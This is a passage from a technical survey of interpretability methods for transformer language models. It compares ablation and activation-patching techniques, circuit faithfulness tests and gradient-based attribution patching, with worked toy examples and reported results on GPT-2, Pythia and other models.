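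The optimal constant equals the mean under two conditions: the loss is a squared error, and the rest of the model is linear in the component's value. Write the output as $B(X)\,a + c(X)$, where the matrix $B(X)$ is independent of $A(X)$. The expected loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|B(X)(a - A(X))\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(a - A(X))^\top Q\,(a - A(X))\big], \qquad Q = \mathbb{E}[B(X)^\top B(X)]$$

The gradient of the expected loss with respect to $a$ is $2Q(a - \mathbb{E}[A(X)])$, which is zero at the mean. In the linear 11-or-9 example, the optimal constant is therefore 10, and its loss equals the mean-ablation score, which is half the resample score. With the readout $|A(x) - 10|$, the optimal constants are 9 and 11 instead of the mean.

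### Ablating GPT-2 small one component at a time

Li and Janson compared six methods on the task with John and Mary, called indirect object identification (IOI). They ablated each attention head and each MLP layer of GPT-2 small separately. One method, counterfactual ablation, replaces the component's value with its value on a copy of the prompt that has different, randomly chosen names. This is the same operation as an activation patch into the clean run. Counterfactual mean ablation uses the component's average value over such prompts.

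| Method | Mean loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

The loss gap is the average KL divergence from the intact model. For the median component, the optimal constant's loss gap is 33.0% of mean ablation's and 17.7% of resample ablation's, so using it instead of the mean avoids about two thirds of the damage. In the linear 11-or-9 example, these shares were 100% and 50%. The loss functions differ, but shares this low suggest that GPT-2 small responds very nonlinearly to a change in one component. The experiment left the beginning-of-sequence position unchanged,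 so disturbing that token does not explain zero ablation's high score.

The average optimal gap is only about 9% of the average gap under mean ablation, well below the median share of 33%. The components that cause the largest gaps under mean ablation therefore probably have the smallest optimal shares. The difference is larger for counterfactual ablation, where the median share is 88.9% but the ratio of the averages is about 12%. Counterfactual and optimal ablation nearly agree on a typical component but disagree strongly on some components with large effects, which are the ones a researcher would want to locate.

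Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the benchmark because the altered prompt shares nearly all its words with the original, so the inserted value seldom conflicts with the rest of the sentence. It is still not a ground truth, because the false names in the altered prompt may mislead later layers and the ablation is not total. The correlation of 0.907 shows that two methods with limited spoofing rank the components similarly.

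The results say little about MLP layers, because 144 of the 156 components are attention heads and only 12 are MLP layers. Even if all 12 were at one end of the ranking, leaving them out would move the median by only six places. The rank correlation is even less informative about them. Suppose two methods ranked every head identically and both put the MLP layers in the top 12 places, but in exactly opposite orders. The squared rank differences would sum to 572, and the correlation would be

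$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 572}{156 \times (156^2 - 1)} \approx 0.999$$

The average gap has the opposite weakness, since a few MLP layers could dominate it. Under mean ablation, the gaps of all 156 components add up to about 6.3, so a single layer with a gap of 3 would make up almost half the total.

Optimal ablation also has more values to fit for an MLP layer than for a head. Li and Janson fit each head's constant in the space of the head's internal output, which has 64 dimensions in GPT-2 small. An MLP layer's constant has 768 entries at each position, 12 times as many. A comparison of the methods on MLP layers would have to report results for each of the 12 layers separately.

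### Does the lowest loss measure importance?

Li and Janson acknowledge that a component's importance has no fully precise definition. They argue for using the lowest loss because, if two replacements remove the same information and one does less damage, the missing information cannot explain the other's extra damage. This is a strong argument against using the zero, mean or resample score to measure lost information, but a component with a low optimal loss may still be important.

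A layer that writes the same vector on every prompt has an optimal loss of zero, because the best constant is that vector. The model might still fail if the layer were zeroed, so a low optimal loss is no evidence that zeroing the layer is safe. Mean ablation has the same limitation.

The score also depends on how often each kind of prompt occurs. Suppose the component in the two-label classifier can take a value that produces any desired pair of probabilities, and that a share $p$ of the prompts has label A. The best constant makes the model give label A the probability $p$ on every prompt, and the expected loss is

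$$-p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The average loss is 0.69 when the labels are equally common, but only 0.20 when 95% of prompts are labelled A, even though the component does the same thing in the model. In the second case, the ablated model always answers "A" and is right on 95% of the prompts. Its loss is about 0.05 on the common prompts and 3.0 on the rare ones, so reporting the loss separately for each label would show this difference.

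A fitted constant might also activate a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use. In the hypothetical dropout-trained model from *Causal scrubbing*, gradient descent could find the zero vector, or any other value that switches on the backup module, because that value gives a low loss. The optimal loss would then be close to zero even though the model normally relies on the ablated module. Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation may activate such dormant mechanisms, but they think a model is unlikely to have many of them for a complex task, since the redundancy would waste capacity. How plausible this is depends on how much redundancy trained transformers have, which cannot be determined from the loss alone.

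The optimal loss can also overstate the lost information. If a component always conveys strong and exact information, there may be no value that later layers treat as "unknown". Every constant is then somewhat misleading, so even the lowest loss includes some spoofing.

A researcher can check for some of these problems by fitting the constants on one set of prompts and scoring them on another, as Li and Janson did in a later experiment on factual recall. This reveals overfitting but would not reveal an activated backup, which would work equally well on new prompts. Examining the ablated model's answers can show whether it gives the same default answer to every prompt.

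### Testing a circuit by ablating the rest of the model

Researchers usually test whether a circuit is enough for a task by ablating everything outside it, as Wang and colleagues did. The circuit, which may consist of components or of connections between them, is faithful if the output still matches the full model's. This test replaces many values at once, so misleading replacements can do more damage than in a single-layer experiment.

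Li and Janson represent GPT-2 small as a graph with 32,491 edges. Each edge carries the embedding or the output of one component to a later component or the final output. About 88% of the edges connect two attention heads. Their search for a good circuit gives each edge a probability of inclusion and adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent, while randomly mixing true and replacement values on some edges. They ran the search separately for each ablation method.

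With circuits of 1,000 edges, about 3% of the graph, the loss on IOI was 32% lower with optimal constants than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resample ablation. The optimal constants achieved this even though they used one vector per component for nearly all token positions, while the other methods could use different values at different positions. Each method was scored on a circuit found for that method, so the figures compare how well small circuits can do under each replacement, not how one fixed circuit does under all four.

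Part of the resampling loss comes from differences between prompt templates. The IOI sentences follow several templates, so a donor prompt may describe a long argument while the original describes finding a bone at a store. Almost every position then receives a value computed from an unrelated word. In the year task, where the model completes a year with a later one, all prompts share one template and differ only in the noun and the year. In a separate check, the circuit found for IOI had a loss of 1.779 with resampling and 0.176 with optimal constants. For the year task, the losses were much closer, at 0.056 and 0.029.

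That check also tested whether fitted constants could make almost any circuit perform the task. With optimal constants, random IOI circuits of 400 to 500 edges had an average loss of 2.723, about 15 times the loss of the circuit the search found. For the year task, the random circuits averaged 0.900. Constants alone evidently cannot produce these behaviours from arbitrary parts of the model. The check trained each circuit's constants for only 200 batches instead of the usual 10,000, although a smaller trial suggested that more training would help random circuits little. The check doesn't rule out that a constant can make up for one or two missing parts in an otherwise good circuit.

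The choice of replacement also affects how good manually found circuits appear. With optimal constants, the best IOI circuit of the same size had a 29% lower loss than the circuit from Wang and colleagues. With the other methods, the search found circuits with fewer edges and an 84–85% lower loss. The manual circuit therefore looks close to the best possible under optimal ablation but poor under the other methods. On the year task, the corresponding reductions in loss were 42% under optimal ablation and 70–84% under the other methods.

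Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, because careful manual analysis probably identified the important components. They assume that the manual circuits are good, which a faithfulness test should establish. The optimal constants may instead compensate for what the manual circuits lack, which would narrow the gap between an adequate circuit and the best one.

The choice of what to ablate matters as much as the choice of replacement. Wang and colleagues ablated whole components outside their circuit, which left intact every connection between the components inside it, including connections they had not claimed were part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated those connections as well, the circuit's logit difference rose from the reported 87% of the full model's to nearly 150%. The higher percentage indicates a worse match, because the isolated circuit preferred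 the right name more strongly than the full model did.

Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit that fills in argument names in Python documentation, in a small transformer without MLP layers. The full model gave the right answer on 56% of prompts, and the circuit did so on 58% in its original test. That test resampled whole components at every token position, although the circuit's description specified both connections and positions. When Miller and colleagues intervened on exactly the connections and positions in the description, the score fell sharply. It rose sharply again when they used means instead of resampled values.

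### A sports circuit that passes one test and fails another

The clearest reversal concerns a circuit in Pythia 2.8B, an open language model from 2023. Nanda and colleagues had identified this circuit, which contains both attention heads and MLP layers, as recalling which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Miller and colleagues measured how often the correct sport had the highest logit of the three. The circuit passed this test when they replaced all activations outside it with their means, but its accuracy fell to zero when they used activations from other prompts instead.

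This result is similar to that of the two-label classifier. With the whole model ablated, accuracy was 33% under mean ablation, which is chance among three sports, and 0% under resampling. The mean removed the information about the athlete's sport, while the resampled values pushed the model towards a different sport. The 0% accuracy indicates that the donors were contrasting prompts, about athletes from other sports. If the donors had been drawn independently from three equally common sports, about a third would have shared the athlete's sport and pushed the model towards the right answer.

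The circuit has a different task in each test. Under mean ablation, the values outside the circuit still contain what all the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a sport, so the circuit only has to supply which sport. Under resampling, it also has to outweigh evidence for a wrong sport. Failing the second test doesn't refute the original finding, because Nanda and colleagues wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have the complete circuit. Miller and colleagues conclude more generally that the ablation is part of the task's definition, so a set of prompts alone does not determine a best circuit.

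The choice of reference set for the mean can make a task easier in the same way. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a small transformer to edit strings, for example by copying or reversing them, and looked for a circuit for each operation. They searched with both zero and mean ablation, and for mean ablation they averaged each activation over prompts that all used the same operation. A mean taken over "reverse" prompts can encode the instruction to reverse the string. The resulting circuit might therefore omit the parts that read the instruction, which zero ablation would show to be necessary. When Mondorf and colleagues tested a circuit on a different operation, they kept the means from the original operation, so some of the measured difference between operations may come from these means.

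### Where the methods agree

Miller and colleagues found that ablating the sports circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact destroys performance under both mean ablation and resampling. This supports the claim that the circuit is necessary, even though the two methods give different results on whether it is sufficient. A plausible reason for this difference is that removing a necessary circuit removes the information needed for the answer, whatever the replacement. In a sufficiency test, the circuit has to work with replacement values in the rest of the model, so the quality of those values matters more.

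More recently, Li and Subramani (2026) tested the necessity of circuits in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They studied six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They selected the top 10% of components for each prompt using two methods that estimate the effect of patching from gradients. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its prompts. In the main experiments, they zeroed the circuit and measured the drop in accuracy. They then repeated the tests using means instead of zeros, with the means computed at each position over altered prompts with different answers.

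The accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for both selection methods. Li and Subramani also computed a necessity score, which is how much more accuracy is lost by ablating the circuit than by ablating a random set of components, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. The average score was 0.56 with zeros and 0.59 with means for circuits from one selection method, and 0.11 and 0.14 for circuits from the other. The selection method therefore affected the score far more than the choice between zeros and means.

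These circuits contain many more MLP layers than the 12 in the GPT-2 comparison, so the agreement is more relevant to MLP layers as a group but less informative about any single layer. With the selection method that gave the higher scores, the addition circuit in the base Gemma model consisted of about 24 of the model's 26 MLP layers and no other components. In the base Llama model, the circuits for individual addition problems included all 28 MLP layers. Removing nearly every MLP layer at once would probably ruin the answer with any replacement, so agreement between zeros and means is unsurprising there. The random comparison set is also supposed to contain as many MLP layers as the circuit, which is impossible for the Gemma addition circuit because only about two MLP layers remain outside it.

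The agreement extends to smaller circuits. Li and Subramani also kept only the components selected for every prompt, which made the circuits from that method roughly a third as large. The accuracy drops under the two ablations still correlated at 0.90 or higher. They did not run resample ablation or test whether the circuits were sufficient on their own, so their results do not contradict the reversal in Pythia.

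Zero and mean ablation agreed somewhat less on circuits made of individual MLP neurons, where their accuracy drops had correlations of 0.86 and 0.80 for the two selection methods. Necessity scores differed most in the two Llama models. With one selection method, the scores were 0.48 and 0.49 when the neurons were set to zero, but 0.39 and 0.36 when set to their means. Some of the damage from zeroing those neurons therefore came from losing their average activity.

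## Activation patching and its two directions

Activation patching can copy an MLP layer's output from the clean run into the corrupted run or the other way round, and the direction affects which layers appear to matter for the behaviour.

### Three runs in each direction

A denoising patch puts a clean value into the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the write of every MLP layer.
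2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the logits.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the write of one MLP layer with the write saved in the first run.

The researcher then repeats the third run for every combination of layer and token position of interest. Patching all 48 MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at ten positions takes 480 runs.

Let $m$ be the layer's write on the clean prompt $x$, and $m'$ its write on the corrupted prompt $x'$. The patch replaces $m'$ with $m$, so it changes the residual stream by

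$$d = m - m'$$

Anything the layer writes on both prompts cancels in $d$. If the logit difference moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the layer's output contained information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

A noising patch reverses the roles of the two runs. The researcher saves the writes from the Colosseum run, records the logits of the Eiffel Tower run, and runs the Eiffel Tower prompt again with one layer's write replaced by $m'$. If the logit difference falls, the clean answer depended on how $m$ differs from $m'$.

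Write $F(x, a)$ for the logit difference when the model runs on $x$ with the layer's write set to $a$. The two effects are

$$E_{\text{denoise}} = F(x', m) - F(x', m'), \qquad E_{\text{noise}} = F(x, m) - F(x, m')$$

Both formulas compare $m$ with $m'$, but in the first, the rest of the stream comes from the corrupted prompt, and in the second, from the clean one. If the logit difference were a linear function of the layer's write, with the same slope on both prompts, the two effects would be equal. They differ when the influence of one layer depends on what the others have written.

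### What a contrasting donor holds fixed

Resample ablation is a noising patch with an unrelated donor, and Heimersheim and Nanda list the two names together. A contrasting donor makes the test more specific.

Suppose a layer's output encodes that the text is English, that the sentence is about a location, and that the landmark is the Eiffel Tower. Patching from a random donor, such as a French sentence about cooking, would change all three, and any of these changes could lower the logit of "Paris". The Colosseum prompt is also an English sentence about a location, so patching from it tests only the effect of changing the landmark.

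The choice of donor prompt determines which information the patch isolates. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest an Italian translation as the donor to find where the model represents the language. To find where the model selects which fact to recall, they compare "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of".

Activation patching cannot detect anything the two prompts share. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that distinguish the two people, but not those that establish that the answer is a country.

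Small changes to a prompt can alter what the experiment tests. In the IOI task, the correct answer to the clean prompt, shortened here to "John and Mary … John", is the second name, "Mary". The table shows four ways to corrupt this prompt, taken from Heimersheim and Nanda and from Nanda's *Attribution Patching*.

| Corrupted prompt | Right answer | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | John, the first name | The answer and its position |
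| Mary and John … Mary | John, the second name | The answer only |
| Mary and John … John | Mary, the first name | The position only |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | None | All the names, and whether one repeats |

In the third row the correct answer is still "Mary", so the clean and corrupted logit differences are nearly equal and the normalised score is useless. A noising patch could still have a large effect. For example, if a component encodes "the answer is the first name", copying that signal into the clean run may make the model answer "John", which it would not do on either prompt without the patch.

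In 2023, Zhang and Nanda measured how much this choice matters in GPT-2 small. The model has three main "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output. When they corrupted only the repeated name, as in the first row, patching detected at most one of the three. When they corrupted the first two names instead, almost every variant of the method detected all three.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts for exploratory work, because these show more precisely what a component responds to. To test a finished explanation, they recommend a wide range of prompts that vary everything the explanation covers.

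### Two layers joined by AND or OR

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show how the two directions can give different results. Suppose MLP layers A and B each write 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Neither layer reads the other's output, and a later component combines the two values into the output. The table shows the result of patching A alone.

| How the output depends on A and B | Clean output | Corrupted output | After denoising A | After noising A |
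|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: both must be 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR: one of them is enough | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the two | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the AND case, denoising A restores none of the output because B still has its corrupted value, and noising A destroys all of it. In the OR case, denoising A restores the whole output, and noising A changes nothing because B still supplies a 1. A and B play the same role, so patching B gives the same results. A noising sweep therefore shows an effect for both layers in the AND case and neither in the OR case, while a denoising sweep does the opposite. Patching the later component that combines A and B has a full effect in every case.

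Let $f(a, b)$ be the output when A writes $a$ and B writes $b$. Denoising A and noising B both leave the model in the state $f(1, 0)$, so the two effects always add up to the full difference between the prompts:

$$\underbrace{f(1,0) - f(0,0)}_{\text{denoising A}} + \underbrace{f(1,1) - f(1,0)}_{\text{noising B}} = f(1,1) - f(0,0)$$

Effects in the same direction don't always add up this way. The two denoising effects sum to 0 in the AND case and to 2 in the OR case, although the full difference is 1 in both. Adding up single-layer scores from one sweep can therefore understate or overstate the layers' combined effect.

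These results change if B reads A's write. Suppose B copies A's write, and only B affects the output directly. Denoising A restores the output because B recomputes its write from the clean value. Denoising B also restores the output, and noising either layer destroys it. Both sweeps therefore identify both layers, but neither shows which layer produced the information and which only passed it on.

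### Sufficiency and necessity for one pair of prompts

If a denoising patch restores the behaviour, the layer's clean output is sufficient to restore it, and if a noising patch damages the behaviour, that output is necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other, as the AND and OR cases show. Both results also depend on the choice of prompt pair.

Another toy model from Heimersheim and Nanda completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in block 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in MLP layer 1 responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize".

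If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, noising shows that both words' embeddings, the head and the neuron are all necessary. Denoising shows that, of these components, only the neuron is sufficient. Restoring the head alone supplies "Nobel" but leaves a random word where "Peace" should be.

Now suppose the corrupted prompt changes only the first word, giving "Table Peace". Denoising the head is enough to restore "Prize", because "Peace" is already in place. Noising the embedding of "Peace" has no effect, because that embedding is the same in both prompts. The head is now sufficient and the embedding of "Peace" no longer appears necessary, even though the model has not changed.

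Suppose the clean and corrupted prompts are about the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. A layer is sufficient if patching its output from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". It is necessary if patching its output from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run makes the model stop favouring "Paris". A layer that only signals that the answer is a city would fail both tests because its output would be the same in both runs, even if the model could not answer without it.

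The Nobel example also shows why a high denoising score doesn't mean that a layer produced the answer by itself. The model computes the neuron's clean value from the clean outputs of everything before it, including the head, so patching the neuron also brings in the head's contribution. A late MLP layer in GPT-2 XL could restore "Paris" because an earlier layer had already retrieved the fact.

Nanda considers sufficiency much stronger evidence than necessity. Many kinds of damage can stop a model from answering "Paris", but few changes would make it answer "Paris" by accident, since it could name many other cities. This argument is persuasive when the score measures the logit of "Paris", but weaker when it measures the logit difference, because a damaging patch can also raise that difference.

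Noising is the more natural choice for the test that replaces everything outside a circuit. In the Nobel example, this test requires all three of the circuit's connections to stay clean: from "Nobel" to the head, from the head to the neuron, and from "Peace" to the neuron. Denoising needs to restore only the first and last of these, because the model then recomputes the rest. It can therefore succeed without identifying the whole circuit.

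### Two ways to corrupt a prompt

The examples so far mostly corrupt a prompt by replacing key words with similar ones, which Zhang and Nanda call symmetric token replacement. The alternative is to keep the words and add random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens. Meng and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 and called it causal tracing. Zhang and Nanda set the scale of the noise to three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings in their experiments.

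Gaussian noise needs no second prompt, so it works when a subject has no close counterpart of the same length. But it provides no natural wrong answer, since a noisy version of "Eiffel Tower" does not point to any other city. Zhang and Nanda had to take the wrong answer from the replacement prompt to compute a logit difference. The result also depends on the strength of the noise. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly weaker noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the right answer.

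The main concern with noise is that it creates embeddings that did not occur in training. Later layers then receive inputs that no text could produce, so their behaviour in the corrupted run may be a poor guide to how they normally work. Token replacement avoids this problem because the corrupted run uses an ordinary sentence.

Zhang and Nanda looked for signs of this problem in GPT-2 small by corrupting the second occurrence of the repeated name in 500 IOI prompts. On clean prompts, the name mover heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Token replacement made the other name correct, and the heads' attention pattern was the same with the two names swapped. Under Gaussian noise, the heads split their attention, giving 0.26 to the originally correct name and 0.21 to the other.

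They interpret the divided attention as a sign that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information. A simpler explanation is that noise on the repeated name removes the clue to which name is correct, and a model working normally without that clue might also divide its attention between the two names.

A second experiment provides better evidence. The name movers depend largely on an earlier group of heads, the S-inhibition heads, whose outputs indicate which name to avoid. If noise only removed information, restoring the clean outputs of these earlier heads should recover the answer under either corruption. It did so under token replacement, with a normalised logit difference of 1.04, but the value was only 0.49 under Gaussian noise. The name movers also did not return to their usual attention pattern under Gaussian noise, so the noise must still have been affecting them in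 some other way.

A third sign came from head 10 in block 0, which earlier work had found to help with the task by detecting the repeated name. Patching this head appeared to harm performance under Gaussian noise but not under token replacement. The head reads the noisy embeddings directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and all of it concerns attention heads in one small model. MLP layers read the same disturbed residual stream, so they probably receive abnormal inputs too. The choice of corruption also changes which MLP layers stand out in factual recall. More recent work mostly avoids the problem. For example, in the main experiments of *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) corrupt prompts by exchanging names or inserting a random token.

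Token replacement leaves some abnormal states, because the patched run combines an MLP output from the Eiffel Tower prompt with the residual stream from the Colosseum prompt. As Li and Janson argue, such conflicts are milder when the two prompts share most of their tokens.

### Estimating the effects with a gradient

Exact patching requires a separate run for each component. This is practical for whole MLP layers, but not for their neurons. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons, so patching each one at every position in a 100-token prompt would require about 31 million runs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

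Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. It treats the score as a straight line near the component's current value and multiplies the slope by the size of the change. For a denoising patch,

$$\hat E = d^\top \nabla_a F(x', a)\big|_{a = m'}$$

where the gradient $\nabla_a F$ gives the slope of the score with respect to each entry of the component's value. For a noising patch, the researcher takes the gradient on the clean prompt at $a = m$. The two forward passes supply the values $m$ and $m'$ for every component, and one backward pass through the network supplies every gradient. Nanda estimates that this makes patching every attention head of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt about 30,000 times faster.

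The estimate is linear, so an MLP layer's score is the sum of its neurons' scores. This makes it easy to divide the layer's estimated effect among its neurons, but the neurons' true effects don't necessarily add up to the layer's true effect.

Researchers usually treat the estimates as a shortlist. Kramár and colleagues rank components by estimated effect and then patch the top ones exactly. This exposes false positives, but a component that wrongly scores near zero may never reach the shortlist. To limit this risk, the team patches random subsets of the remaining components and calculates how large an effect they could have missed.

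### Where a straight line fails

Attribution patching can misestimate the effect of a patch in either direction. In the earlier examples, the layer writes 11 on the clean prompt and 9 on the corrupted one. Suppose a later neuron stays off until the write exceeds 10, and the score is $\max(0, a - 10)$, where $a$ is the write. A denoising patch raises the score from 0 to 1, but attribution patching estimates no effect because the slope at 9 is zero. A noising patch lowers the score by 1, but attribution patching estimates a drop of 2 because the slope at 11 is 1 and the write changes by −2.

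Kramár and colleagues found the same problem in attention, where an attention weight close to 0 or 1 hardly responds to small changes but may respond strongly to a full patch. They reduced the error by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

They also identified a second source of false negatives, in which a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the score by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through later layers, so its total effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimated total is 5 − 5 = 0, and the neuron falls to the bottom of the ranking.

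To break up such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues calculated the estimate repeatedly, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer, and averaged the absolute values. In Pythia-12B, this greatly improved the ranking of three important neurons that the basic method had missed. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which is consistent with indirect effects cancelling much of the direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so a different kind of cancellation must have hidden it.

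The method's accuracy for whole MLP layers is less certain. In Nanda's early tests on GPT-2 small, the estimates were good for most layer outputs but poor for MLP0 and for the full residual stream. Nanda thinks MLP0 acts as an extension of the token embedding in this model, so changing its output is like swapping one word for another, which is unlikely to have a linear effect. The outputs of early layers are also large relative to the rest of the stream, so normalisation makes the response less linear. Kramár and colleagues recommend exact patching for whole layers, which usually requires a manageable amount of compute.

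### What the second-order correction measured

Zhang and Wang derived a correction from the next term of the Taylor expansion, which describes how the slope itself changes along the patch:

$$\hat E_2 = \hat E + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the component's value. The full matrix would be too large to compute, but the formula uses only the product $Hd$, which takes one more backward pass.

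The correction still uses only information from the starting point. In the 11-or-9 example, the curvature at 9 is zero, so the corrected estimate is still zero. Zhang and Wang therefore also tested a version that divides the patch into equal steps and recalculates the slope and curvature at each one. With five steps, the starting points are 9, 9.4, 9.8, 10.2 and 10.6. The last two lie beyond the bend and contribute 0.4 each, so the estimate is 0.8, much closer to the true value of 1.

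The table gives some of their results. Each figure is the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
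| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The five-step correction removed more than 80% of the error on IOI in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error, because the patch was so large that the curvature at the starting point was misleading. On factual recall, large errors remained even after five steps. The factual prompts had a random token in one position, so curvature may also have varied sharply along those patches. Exact patching is therefore safer for factual recall, the task researchers have used most to study MLP layers.

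Zhang and Wang report that, for individual MLP neurons, one correction step reduced the error by 56–67% when they patched the neuron's input, before the activation function, but by only 2–7% when they patched its output. The response to patching the output is already close to linear, so there is little curvature to correct. The same summary gives 72–90% for attention heads. That range does not match their main table, where one step removed at most 62% of the error in 13 of the 14 model-task combinations, so the neuron figures also deserve some caution.

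The activation function's curvature predicted the error poorly. Across three model families, the curvature of the network's full response was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated. A correction based only on the activation function produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. The error mostly arises in later layers, so a researcher can't predict it by examining the patched MLP layer alone.

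A correction that is large relative to the original estimate can be a sign of a large error. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang flagged every component for which the ratio of correction to estimate exceeded 0.3. This caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) replaces some of the gradient estimates with direct measurements. The researchers observed that on a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. They divided a budget of 256 exact patches per layer between two groups of neurons. The first group was a sample with both large and small estimates, and they used its median error to correct the estimate for every neuron they had not measured. The second group was the neurons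 with the largest estimates.

In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error for MLP neurons by 17–26% across three tasks, compared with using the same computing time entirely on the largest estimates. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate effects for single components do not guarantee a faithful circuit when a researcher patches many of them together. In the AND case, for example, exact denoising would correctly give each layer an effect of zero, even though restoring both would bring back the whole answer.

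## Separating an MLP layer's contribution from attention's

MLP and attention layers work on each other's output, so a score for one of them may include the other's work.

Patching the whole residual stream is the least effective way to separate an MLP layer's contribution from attention's, because it replaces the outputs of all earlier MLP and attention layers at once. Comparing patches before and after one block can at best narrow the search to that block, which adds both an attention output and an MLP output.

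Even what a single MLP layer adds to the residual stream depends on other layers, because in the standard arrangement the layer's input includes the output of attention in the same block.

Some models run the two in parallel. In GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, both layers of a block read the same stream:

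$$r_{\ell+1} = r_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(r_\ell)) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(r_\ell))$$

When a block runs its attention and MLP layers in parallel, neither layer can affect the other, and the attention layer's output first reaches an MLP layer in the next block. The difficulty of separating their contributions therefore arises between blocks, but not within one.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

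Suppose a model has one block, no normalisation and a residual stream that starts at 0. Attention adds 2 to the stream. The MLP layer then adds 3 times the amount by which the stream exceeds 1, or nothing if the stream is below 1. The stream is now 2, so the MLP layer adds 3, and the output is 2 + 3 = 5.

| Intervention | Attention's write | MLP's write | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 5 | – |
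| Zero attention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Zero the MLP | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Zero attention, but hold the MLP's write at 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Zero attention only in what the MLP reads | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Zeroing attention lowers the output by 5, which is attention's total effect. The direct effect is 2, the part that reaches the output without passing through a later layer. The indirect effect is the other 3, which passes through the MLP layer. The MLP layer's total effect of 3 is entirely direct because no layer follows it.

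The two total effects, which measure how much the output falls without each layer, add up to 8, although the output is only 5 and zeroing both layers together lowers it by only 5. The MLP layer's 3 is counted twice, once for the MLP layer and once for attention, because attention causes the MLP layer to write it. The direct contributions, which measure what each layer itself adds to the final sum, are 2 and 3, and do add up to 5. But they attribute the 3 entirely to the MLP layer, which would not have written it without attention.

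Direct and indirect effects also respond differently to the size of a change. Suppose a patch lowers attention's write from 2 to 1 instead of to 0. The direct effect halves, from 2 to 1, but the indirect effect stays at 3 because a stream value of 1 is already too low for the MLP layer to write anything.

In this example, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because the output is a plain sum. They may not add up if the model applies a final normalisation or if the score is a probability.

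### Patching a single write

Patching one MLP layer's output measures that layer's total effect and leaves the attention output of the same block unchanged. In a sequential block, patching the attention output also makes the MLP layer recompute. Comparing the two scores is therefore slightly unfair, because only the attention score includes a response from the block's other component. A researcher can correct this by holding the block's MLP output at its original value during the attention patch. This correction is unnecessary in GPT-J, whose blocks are not sequential.

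As in the "Nobel Peace" example, a patched MLP write includes the effect of attention's earlier write. Suppose that in the one-block model attention writes 0 on the corrupted prompt, so the MLP layer writes 0 and the output is 0. Copying the MLP layer's clean value of 3 into this run raises the output to 3, but the MLP layer wrote 3 in the clean run only because attention had written 2.

### Direct logit attribution

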